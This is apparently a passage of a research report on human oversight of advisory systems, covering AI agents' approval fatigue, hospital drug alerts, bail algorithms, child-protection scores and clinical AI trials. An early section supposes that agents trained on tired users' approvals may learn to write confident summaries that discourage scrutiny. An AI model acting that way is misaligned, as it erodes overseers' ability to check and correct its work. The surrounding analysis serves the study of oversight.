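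The logs also can't show how often people were harmed. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, since someone who regrets a decision may never return to say so. The logs can't show what people would have believed or done without Claude, either; a friend might have agreed with the same suspicion about a partner. Moderate or severe potential became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could reflect changes in who gave feedback or what they discussed.

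This method would probably have missed the influence in the judgment-call trial. Sharma and colleagues filtered out purely technical conversations, which might well have included an analyst's conversation with a coding agent about which statistical method to use. Even if her conversation had stayed in the sample, she would have expressed no regret, because she had received a reasonable argument and did not know that a coin flip had determined it.

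### Agents that take many steps

An agent that takes hundreds of actions poses a further problem, because the operator may not have time to consider each one. An operator with an hour to check 600 steps has six seconds for each. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents wear down the abilities people need to oversee them. Users suffer approval fatigue, and they would also have to follow the agent's plans, reasoning and use of other software, which happen faster than anyone can review.

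Like Buijsman and colleagues, Mitchell and colleagues expect people to lose skills through lack of practice. This could affect the agents too. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train a model, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the model may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny, even if developers don't intend this.

There is good evidence that human attention is scarce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for human input. The software engineer Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that Anthropic's study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. The delays show that the agents do wait for people, but also give a company a reason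 to remove the waiting.

According to the newsletter writer mvidmar, Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission requests, and in August 2026 Anthropic made a mode without these routine requests the default on several paid plans. The approval rate doesn't show whether users were still reading the requests, though they refused about one in 14.

Some evidence suggests that people adapt better than Mitchell and colleagues expect. dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step, but interrupt it more often on complex tasks. They seem to save their attention for harder work. However, the number of interruptions doesn't show whether they came at the right moments. Users who supervise this way also give up operator authority over any consequential step they haven't approved.

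Expertise also seems to help. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less. Unlike the judgment-call trial, this test had invalid answers for experts to catch. With only 20 people and one session, the study can't show whether the experts would stay as careful after a year.

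The evidence for declining skills is mixed. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts and on a study of brain activity in people writing essays, which is a very different task from supervising an agent. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a randomised trial with 52 developers. AI assistance lowered their scores on a comprehension test, except among those who used it for explanations rather than delegation. The trial supports the argument about learning new skills but provides little evidence about losing old ones. The results also suggest that the harm depends on how people use the assistant, although developers who ask for explanations may just be more eager to learn.

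Nobody seems to have tested the whole feedback loop from tired users to worse agents. The loop is plausible because the high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations show that users can approve of responses that don't serve them well.

Mitchell and colleagues consider three replies: that people will adapt, that better tools will solve the problem and that well-aligned agents won't need close oversight. They answer that agents are improving faster than people can adapt, and that better explanations still require an attentive reader. They also doubt that training agents on users' preferences can replace oversight if those users have stopped judging carefully. These answers are strongest as arguments against relying on any single remedy. Their own proposals include having users record an opinion first, grouping related actions for review, rotating staff and, as Neely also recommends,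 planting known errors. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use against the reviewers it is meant to support.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends requiring human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is, and requiring fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. These criteria would direct attention to actions such as deleting records or sending payments, but would probably not make an agent stop before choosing to measure yield per hectare, because an analyst can reverse that choice in seconds. Yet in the judgment-call trial, four such choices were enough to predict most of the final recommendations.

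## Records of deployed systems in hospitals, courts and child protection

The trial with randomly assigned opinions took each analyst about an hour, whereas hospitals, courts and child protection agencies have recorded for years how their staff respond to advice they may refuse. These records cover real patients, defendants and children. But nobody planted the errors in these cases, so a record usually shows that a professional overrode a recommendation but not whether she was right.

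### Drug-safety alerts

Prescribers reject most of the drug-safety alerts they see, whereas participants in laboratory experiments often accepted wrong advice. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that, in one set of Canadian hospital records, staff overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts they received in 2023.

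Clinicians therefore have the right to override alerts, and they use it constantly. To assess these decisions, researchers have pharmacists or doctors review patients' charts and judge whether each override was appropriate under published guidelines. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, and it depended heavily on the type of alert. The table gives results from one of these studies, which covered outpatient care between 2009 and 2011. The last column is calculated from the other two.

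| Reason for alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48 |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Poor kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but reviewers approved of nearly all the allergy overrides and few of the kidney ones. Information that prescribers have and the software lacks may explain some of the difference. Prescribers who override allergy alerts commonly say that the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction, which may not be recorded in the software. Kidney alerts are usually based mainly on a laboratory result, which the software already has.

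The reviewers' judgments are uncertain too. Two of the studies covered intensive care in the second half of 2016, yet reviewers judged none of the overrides of drug-interaction alerts appropriate in one and 82% appropriate in the other. The studies may have differed in their alerts or in their criteria. Reviewers within each study usually agreed closely, but this shows only that they applied the same criteria consistently. They also relied partly on the reasons prescribers gave, and prescribers who wrote "will monitor", one of the most common reasons, may not have done so. Harm to patients would be a better test, but only five of the 23 studies looked for it. Those five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm from drugs.

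### Repetition and alert fatigue

Researchers often blame high override rates on alert fatigue. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested two explanations for this fatigue. One is "cognitive overload", in which clinicians receive too much information to separate useful alerts from useless ones. The other is "desensitization", in which they respond less and less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

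Ancker and colleagues analysed records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, covering 2010 to mid-2013. The clinicians received roughly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. At that rate, a clinician who received five reminders per visit would accept them about half as often as one who received three. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. These results fit overload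 better than desensitization. But Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so desensitization may affect responses to some alerts.

Rejecting a repeated alert is often reasonable, because a doctor who has already decided that a patient doesn't need a test has no reason to change her mind when the same reminder reappears. Nearly a third of the drug alerts in the New York records were repeats. But she may also stop reading new alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter. In *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of the field, nurses in UK hospitals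 who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than ten, although self-reports are weak evidence of what they missed.

Timing also affects how staff respond to alerts. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. One participant reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them, which is disuse rather than careful disagreement.

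Hospitals can reduce overrides by removing repeated and badly timed alerts, which would leave clinicians' authority intact. They can also block flagged orders, but this takes away the prescriber's right to reject the alert. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, while reminders stopped 1%.

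### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Judges in Kentucky decide whether an arrested person must put up money to leave jail before trial. Before June 2011, they could already see an algorithm's prediction of whether the person would be rearrested or miss a court date. A new law then required them to consider the prediction and recommended that they not demand money if the risk was low or moderate. They could still reject the recommendation, and they face no penalty for ignoring the predictions, according to The Intercept (2020).

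The law changed decisions at first. The Intercept reports that in a 2018 study, the law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. By the start of 2016, more than half of this rise had disappeared as judges returned to their old practices. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimate that if judges had always followed the recommendations, the share of defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 points, but it rose by four. The four-point rise is smaller than the 13-point rise partly because some people released without bail would otherwise have posted it and gone home anyway.

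Kentucky's judges therefore kept effective as well as formal authority over most of their decisions, but the bail records can't show whether they used it well. When a judge jails someone whom the algorithm rated low-risk, nobody learns whether he would have stayed out of trouble, whereas the mistake is visible if she releases someone who then commits a crime. This makes a judge who overrides recommendations to release people much less likely to be proved wrong than one who follows them.

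Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. In June 2011, the reform added a recommendation for low and moderate scores only. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, and Albright estimates that judges had already been using the predictions in about 80% of cases. Albright compared how decisions changed on either side of the cut-off and found that, for people near it, the recommendation made judges 30% to 40% more likely to grant release without money bail.

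The effect was also large where the algorithm gave the judge no new information. Someone arrested for a minor offence with no criminal history is obviously low-risk, yet the share of these cases in which judges did not demand money rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges because the legislature would take some of the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), also says that judges who depart from a recommendation may receive more blame.

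If so, advice can put pressure on the operator even when nobody intends to punish refusal, because it changes who answers for a bad result. The decisions alone don't reveal the judges' motives, though, and some judges may have thought they ought to respect the legislature's policy. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) gives some support to the blame explanation. In interviews, judges in four large US criminal courts described using risk scores strategically to manage competing pressures from the institutions around them.

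The Kentucky judges also used their discretion unevenly. Before the reform, Black and white defendants were about equally likely to be released without money bail. The recommendation raised that rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Black defendants ended up 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If every judge had followed the recommendations, the gap would have been 3.3 points, due to Black defendants' higher average risk scores.

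Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect came from differences between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the lenient recommendations less often, for defendants of both races. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that a 2019 version of Albright's paper also found individual judges overriding low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. Either way, identical scores and recommendations would not have given a legislature consistent decisions, because it left judges free to decide when to follow them.

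### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a system in which a fault let them check whether people overrode its advice when they should have. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of possible child abuse or neglect. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" a report, which means a social worker will visit the family. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given call workers a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool uses county records, including criminal justice and behavioural health data, to predict whether a child will be removed from home or become the subject of another report.

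If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the call worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation. This requirement is a hard stop, but investigation is not strictly mandatory, and staff declined to investigate about a third of these cases.

The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, making some of the scores the tool showed too low and others too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared them with the scores the call workers had seen and the actions they had taken.

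| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Among reports with the same displayed score, workers investigated those whose scores the fault had lowered at about twice the rate of the others, so they were not simply following the score. Social workers who visited these families opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the other families investigated in the same score range. The extra investigations were therefore not just the result of general suspicion.

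These results are strong evidence for operator authority, because an automatic system would have dismissed some reports that the call workers recognised as serious. The workers had an advantage over the tool because they had heard the call, which it did not use, and had learned to judge reports from the county's records before it existed. They could also open the county's data system, where a family's history was still correct even when the tool had read it as zero.

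The tool did not explain its score or display the data behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the inputs might have helped workers notice the zeros, or might have looked so complete that they stopped checking the original records. In this case the workers could judge independently of the tool because they had access to a separate source of information.

The recalculated score, however, is what the tool should have shown, not the true risk to a child, so workers who agreed with it may have shared its mistakes. Social workers' decisions provide an independent check, but only for families they visited. Call workers were also better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Their correction of overestimates was clear only in the highest range, and an overestimate can subject a family to a needless, intrusive investigation.

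Workers who ignored the score entirely would also have appeared to correct it. That can't be the whole explanation, because workers investigated 58% of the highest-risk reports before the tool was introduced and 71% afterward. But the investigation rate for these reports hardly varied with the displayed score, even when that score was more than 12 points too low. It is not obvious how the tool could have raised the rate if its scores mattered so little. Perhaps it taught workers which parts of a family's history to look at, but De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test this.

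### Targets and discipline at naviHealth

Allegheny's call workers could override a high score if a supervisor agreed. At naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, supervisors may have made it harder for staff to depart from a tool's estimates. The company helped manage care after hospital stays for members of Medicare Advantage plans, which are government-funded, run by private insurers and mainly cover older Americans. Its nH Predict tool compared each patient with records of about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient would need.

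The news organisation STAT reported that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, so if the goal applied to each patient, an employee could not have added a day without missing the goal. If it applied to the average across her patients, she could have given one patient four extra days only by shortening other patients' stays by about four days in total.

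Patients' families have sued UnitedHealth, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. Their complaint, which cites STAT, alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who didn't follow the model, regardless of whether patients needed more care. If this is true, the tool was coercive in practice even if its software only made recommendations, because the pressure came from the organisation, as with NarxCare.

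UnitedHealth replies that it uses the tool only as a guide. When the families sued in 2023, the company said that the tool doesn't make coverage decisions and that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of each member's plan. This reply describes the tool's official role but doesn't settle what managers expected of the staff who used it, since a company can call a prediction a guide and still punish them for departing from it.

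No court has decided whether it did. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts with members, as Becker's Payer Issues reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The families say the plan documents promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians. The contract claims therefore depend partly on whether those clinicians had effective authority over the decisions or only formal authority.

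In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The documents could show how managers enforced the target. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the company to amend its answer to the complaint and extended the families' deadline for naming expert witnesses to 14 October (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

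News reports and social media posts often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a newsletter article by a critic of health insurers, traces the figure to the complaint in that lawsuit, which alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. For 1,000 denials, that would mean two appeals and roughly two reversals. The other 998 denials might have been mostly right or mostly wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal but many sick patients never try.

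Two federal inspector general reports in June 2026 found that UnitedHealthcare and two other large insurers denied requests for post-hospital care more often than their peers did, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge dismisses UnitedHealth’s defamation lawsuit against the Guardian*. Both reports drew attention to naviHealth's part in these decisions. A higher denial rate is consistent with pressure on staff, but it could also come from stricter coverage policies or a different mix of requests.

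### Loss of skill over time

Staff may become less able to judge when to refuse a tool's recommendation, even in an organisation that never punishes refusal. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether call workers hired after the tool's introduction would catch as many errors as colleagues who had learned the job without it. *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge's 1983 essay quoted by the EDPS, describes the general problem in industrial plants. An operator who only monitors an automated process gets little practice, as Buijsman and colleagues also warn. She also learns less about how the plant behaves, because people learn that mainly by acting and seeing the results.

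Bainbridge pointed out that operators usually have to take over when conditions are abnormal, so they need more skill than someone who runs the plant every day. She also argued that early automated plants depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Human oversight could therefore appear to work at a plant until its experienced staff left, which is a reason not to assume that Allegheny's results will last.

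She proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift or, if that was impossible, training them on simulators. She admitted that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen. The more reliable the automation, the more an organisation has to spend on training, because operators get less practice on the job.

The best-known recent evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the video, but still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from before the centres had the system.

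| Examinations | Patients | Patients in whom doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, three months after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the doctors had become less skilled, patients examined without the AI would be worse off than before doctors began using it, and doctors might also be less likely to notice growths that the AI missed.

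Other explanations are possible, because the study was observational and compared different patients at different times. The centres also carried out more examinations in the later period, 1,382 compared with 795, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Examinations that used AI also had a lower detection rate than those done before the AI was introduced. This supports the other explanations, because it would be surprising if the only change were that doctors had lost skill at working without AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

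Three months also seems a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose their skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively when it was off. This habit would harm patients just as much while it lasted, but doctors could probably reverse it more quickly than a loss of skill. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then measure how many adenomas each group finds without AI over the following months.

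## Field trials of advice and of compulsion in clinics

Randomised trials can show whether a tool caused a change, which the colonoscopy study could not. Few such trials have measured real orders or patients' health in working clinics. Two that did took place at the same Philadelphia hospitals. One tested a block on a dangerous prescription, and the other tested a warning that prescribers could override.

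### A near-hard stop on a dangerous pair of drugs

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. In a trial published in *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania randomly assigned 1,981 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to a new alert about this combination or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber.

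The new alert was a "nearly hard stop", a pop-up window with the message that the system could not process the order. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes two ways past it. The prescriber could state that the antibiotic was for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weakened immune systems, or leave the ordering system and call the pharmacist. For any other use, the alert was therefore a hard stop. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls the workaround deliberately inconvenient.

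The researchers counted a response as desired if the prescriber did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) with the near-hard stop and 20 of 148 (14%) with usual practice. The ten-minute limit may exaggerate the difference, since a pharmacist's call could have changed an order later.

The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had gone without a drug they needed. The delays, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying the block "actually hurt people".

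The designers had not foreseen these cases. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), a review that includes the trial, describes the delayed antibiotic as necessary for treatment, but the exception on the screen covered only prevention. It describes the loss of warfarin as inadvertent. The trial's main measure would probably have counted all four delays as successes, because a prescriber who gives up on a necessary drug doesn't reorder it either.

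It is unclear whether the block did more good than harm. At the usual-practice rate, prescribers would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the block stopped about 85 more. If a delay is as bad as a serious bleed, the block outweighed the four delays only if stopping those 85 orders prevented more than four serious bleeds, or about one for every 21 orders. The trial measured orders, not bleeds, so it can't show whether this happened. Four delays are also too few to estimate the true rate of delays well.

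The ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that denying it to the control group would be unethical. It agreed on condition that somebody monitored patients for harm. A hospital that had installed the block without a trial would have seen a fourfold improvement in prescribing and might never have looked for delays.

### An alert that asked for a reason

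*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested a milder alert in a trial of 1,963 clinicians. The alert appeared when a clinician ordered warfarin with a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), such as the painkiller ibuprofen. To continue, the clinician had to enter a reason for overriding it, according to the registration on Veeva. The control group saw a commercial alert that required no response.

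| | Near-hard stop | Alert requiring a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drug combined with warfarin | trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | NSAID |
| Control group | call from a pharmacist | passive alert |
| Desired response with the new alert | 57% | 25% |
| Desired response in the control group | 14% | 28% |

Requiring a reason did not improve prescribing. The adjusted odds of an inappropriate order were 22% higher with the new alert, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 31% lower to 116% higher, so a modest benefit is still possible. The trial gives little support to the idea that typing a reason makes prescribers reconsider.

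The two trials don't isolate the effect of blocking an order, because they involved different drugs and different control groups. Prescribers may have considered the painkillers less dangerous or harder to replace. Researchers would have to randomly assign prescribers to either a block or an alert they could override, for the same pair of drugs, to isolate the effect.

Prompts that clinicians can override can also change orders considerably. Gohil and colleagues (2024) ran a trial in 59 US hospitals with prompts that estimated each pneumonia patient's risk of a drug-resistant infection. Patients at low risk probably didn't need an extended-spectrum antibiotic, a type that works against more kinds of bacteria. Hospitals with the prompts had 28.4% fewer days of treatment with these drugs in the first three days of a patient's stay, according to the American Pharmacists Association's *Electronic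 prompts could improve antibiotic selection for pneumonia*. Length of stay and time until transfer to intensive care did not change.

The hospitals with prompts also gave their doctors education and feedback, so the prompts may not account for all of the improvement. But unlike a standard interaction warning, the prompts gave the doctor an estimate for the particular patient that she could not easily have made herself.

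### Reviews of hard stops and other alerts

In 2018, Powers and colleagues at Yale University reviewed 32 studies of hard stops, and Bresnick describes the results in *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. Depending on the measure, 79% or 88% of the studies found an improvement. Hospitals reported fewer blood clots in trauma patients, fewer allergic reactions to drugs and fewer unnecessary MRI scans for back pain.

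Only four of the studies compared hard stops directly with soft ones. Three favoured the hard stop, including one in which it saved more money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. The fourth, on reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, found no difference. None compared how often patients were harmed, so the review can't show whether delays like those in Philadelphia are common.

Users also found ways around hard stops. When one hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template, some avoided the template, and the hospital collected no more of this information than before. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the hard stop. Doctors often completed a compulsory pain assessment in the fastest way they could, even if the record was inaccurate and contradictory.

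Such workarounds can be worse than an open override because a false entry hides the doctor's disagreement and may mislead the next person who reads the record. Staff accepted hard stops more readily at hospitals that had involved them in the design, revised it several times and responded quickly to complaints. One study attributed acceptance to how rarely the hard stops appeared.

Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts of all kinds. Alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them, but less often in the better-designed studies. Eight of the 13 randomised trials found a benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies, most of which had not allowed for seasonal changes in prescribing. Only 11 studies reported on patients' health, and seven of those found an improvement. The review separates alerts that interrupt prescribers from those that don't, but this doesn't show whether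 prescribers could refuse, since soft stops and hard stops both interrupt them.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Newer trials have tested AI tools that clinicians could ignore. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, see the patients there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult, a tool based on the language model GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

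Clinicians had to press a button to consult an earlier version of the tool. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (2026), Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues found that use of this version rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024, but that clinicians might skip it when a case looked familiar. They warned that overconfident clinicians would ask for advice too rarely. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda wanted a version that would intervene at key decisions without causing alert fatigue.

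The version in the trial automatically analysed the officer's notes and displayed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. Officers could accept, change or ignore its suggestions, and Penda offered no incentive to follow them. The tool therefore preserved operator authority and, as far as the published account shows, was non-coercive.

Physicians who reviewed 2,000 consultations rated the records of officers with AI Consult more highly. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. The trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly, diagnosed high blood pressure or referred malnourished children. Spending on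 antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents per patient to run.

The tool did not clearly change patients' short-term health. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. Failure occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher).

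The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, which may explain why the adjusted result points the other way. The busiest clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, so any difference in failure rates between clinics would distort the raw comparison. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

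The officers often declined good advice. Reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers judged the officers' responses to the advice justified in only 28% of cases.

These officers clearly did not accept the tool's advice automatically. If the reviewers were right, though, most of the officers' departures from it were mistakes, and few refusals of such accurate advice could be correct. The officers may have had reasons the reviewers couldn't see, such as a patient being unable to afford a test, but the trial doesn't show how often that happened.

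### AI stethoscopes in British general practice

Unlike the officers in Kenya, who received advice without having to do anything extra, British doctors in the TRICORDER trial had to pick up a new device. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 205 general practices either to receive AI stethoscopes and training or to continue as usual. The device records heart sounds and an ECG for 15 seconds, and its algorithms report whether the patient may have heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) or heart valve disease. Clinicians decided when to use it, and most practices eventually used it rarely or not at all.

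After 12 months, practices with the stethoscopes had not detected significantly more heart failure. The rate of new diagnoses was 6% lower than in the other practices (95% confidence interval 14% lower to 2% higher). Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* reports no significant overall increase for the other two conditions either.

Low use is a likely reason. The 972 clinicians who used the device recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each. Even if no patient was examined twice, the examinations covered under 2% of the 701,933 patients registered with those practices. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reports that 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently after 12 months. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*,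 one of the researchers explains that the device added steps and connected poorly with existing record systems.

Patients examined with the stethoscope were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients who were not. The researchers see this as a sign that the stethoscope works when doctors use it. But doctors probably used it on patients they already suspected of having heart problems, and matching patients on their records can't fully correct for that. Further tests also showed that two-thirds of the people flagged for heart failure did not have it. Doctors who stopped using the stethoscope may have judged that it wasn't worth the time, and the trial can't show that they were wrong.

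An earlier trial, of advice based on ECGs, had a better result. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes the trial, in which 120 primary care teams with 22,641 patients tested an algorithm that looks for a weakly pumping heart. Doctors diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients with the algorithm's help and 1.6% without it. Automatic ECG readings may demand less of a busy doctor than adopting a new instrument, although the trials also differed in other ways.

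### Hard stops with a quick exception

The near-hard stop changed what prescribers did far more than the alert requiring a reason, but it delayed treatment for patients whose needs its designers had not foreseen. The Kenyan officers and British doctors could reject advice without overriding a block, even when the advice was right. A hard stop with a quick, accountable exception is a possible compromise when the danger is serious, the rule is nearly always right, and the few legitimate exceptions are too varied to list in advance.

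The exception has to be quick because its main purpose is to prevent harmful delays. Suppose a faster way past the block in the Philadelphia trial had cut the delays from four to one without letting more orders through. The block would then have needed to prevent only one serious bleed in 85 stopped orders to break even. The acceptable wait depends on the patient. Waiting an hour for a pharmacist to call back may be fine for a routine prescription but not for an urgent infection. If no pharmacist is available, the doctor should be able to release the order herself and have a pharmacist review it afterwards.

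The exception should also allow reasons the designers didn't think of, unlike the Philadelphia screen, which accepted only one reason. The blocked order should stay visible as unfinished until somebody releases or cancels it, so that a patient doesn't lose a drug by accident.

A box for typing a reason made no clear difference in the second Philadelphia trial, so accountability requires more than that. The system should record who released the order and why, and a colleague should check a sample of the reasons against the patients' charts. This would help reveal both false entries and legitimate exceptions that the rule should include. Deliberate inconvenience only penalises doctors for refusing, whereas a call to a pharmacist may give them information they lack.

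If a pharmacist must approve the exception, the doctor no longer has operator authority, and the hospital should say so and make the pharmacist answerable for a refusal. After the trial, the Philadelphia hospitals relied on pharmacists to call prescribers who ordered both drugs. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year still received the combination, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

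The middle course still needs a trial against both a hard stop and an ordinary warning. For each design, researchers would have to count the dangerous orders it prevented and the patients who waited for a drug they needed.

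## Accident and incident investigations

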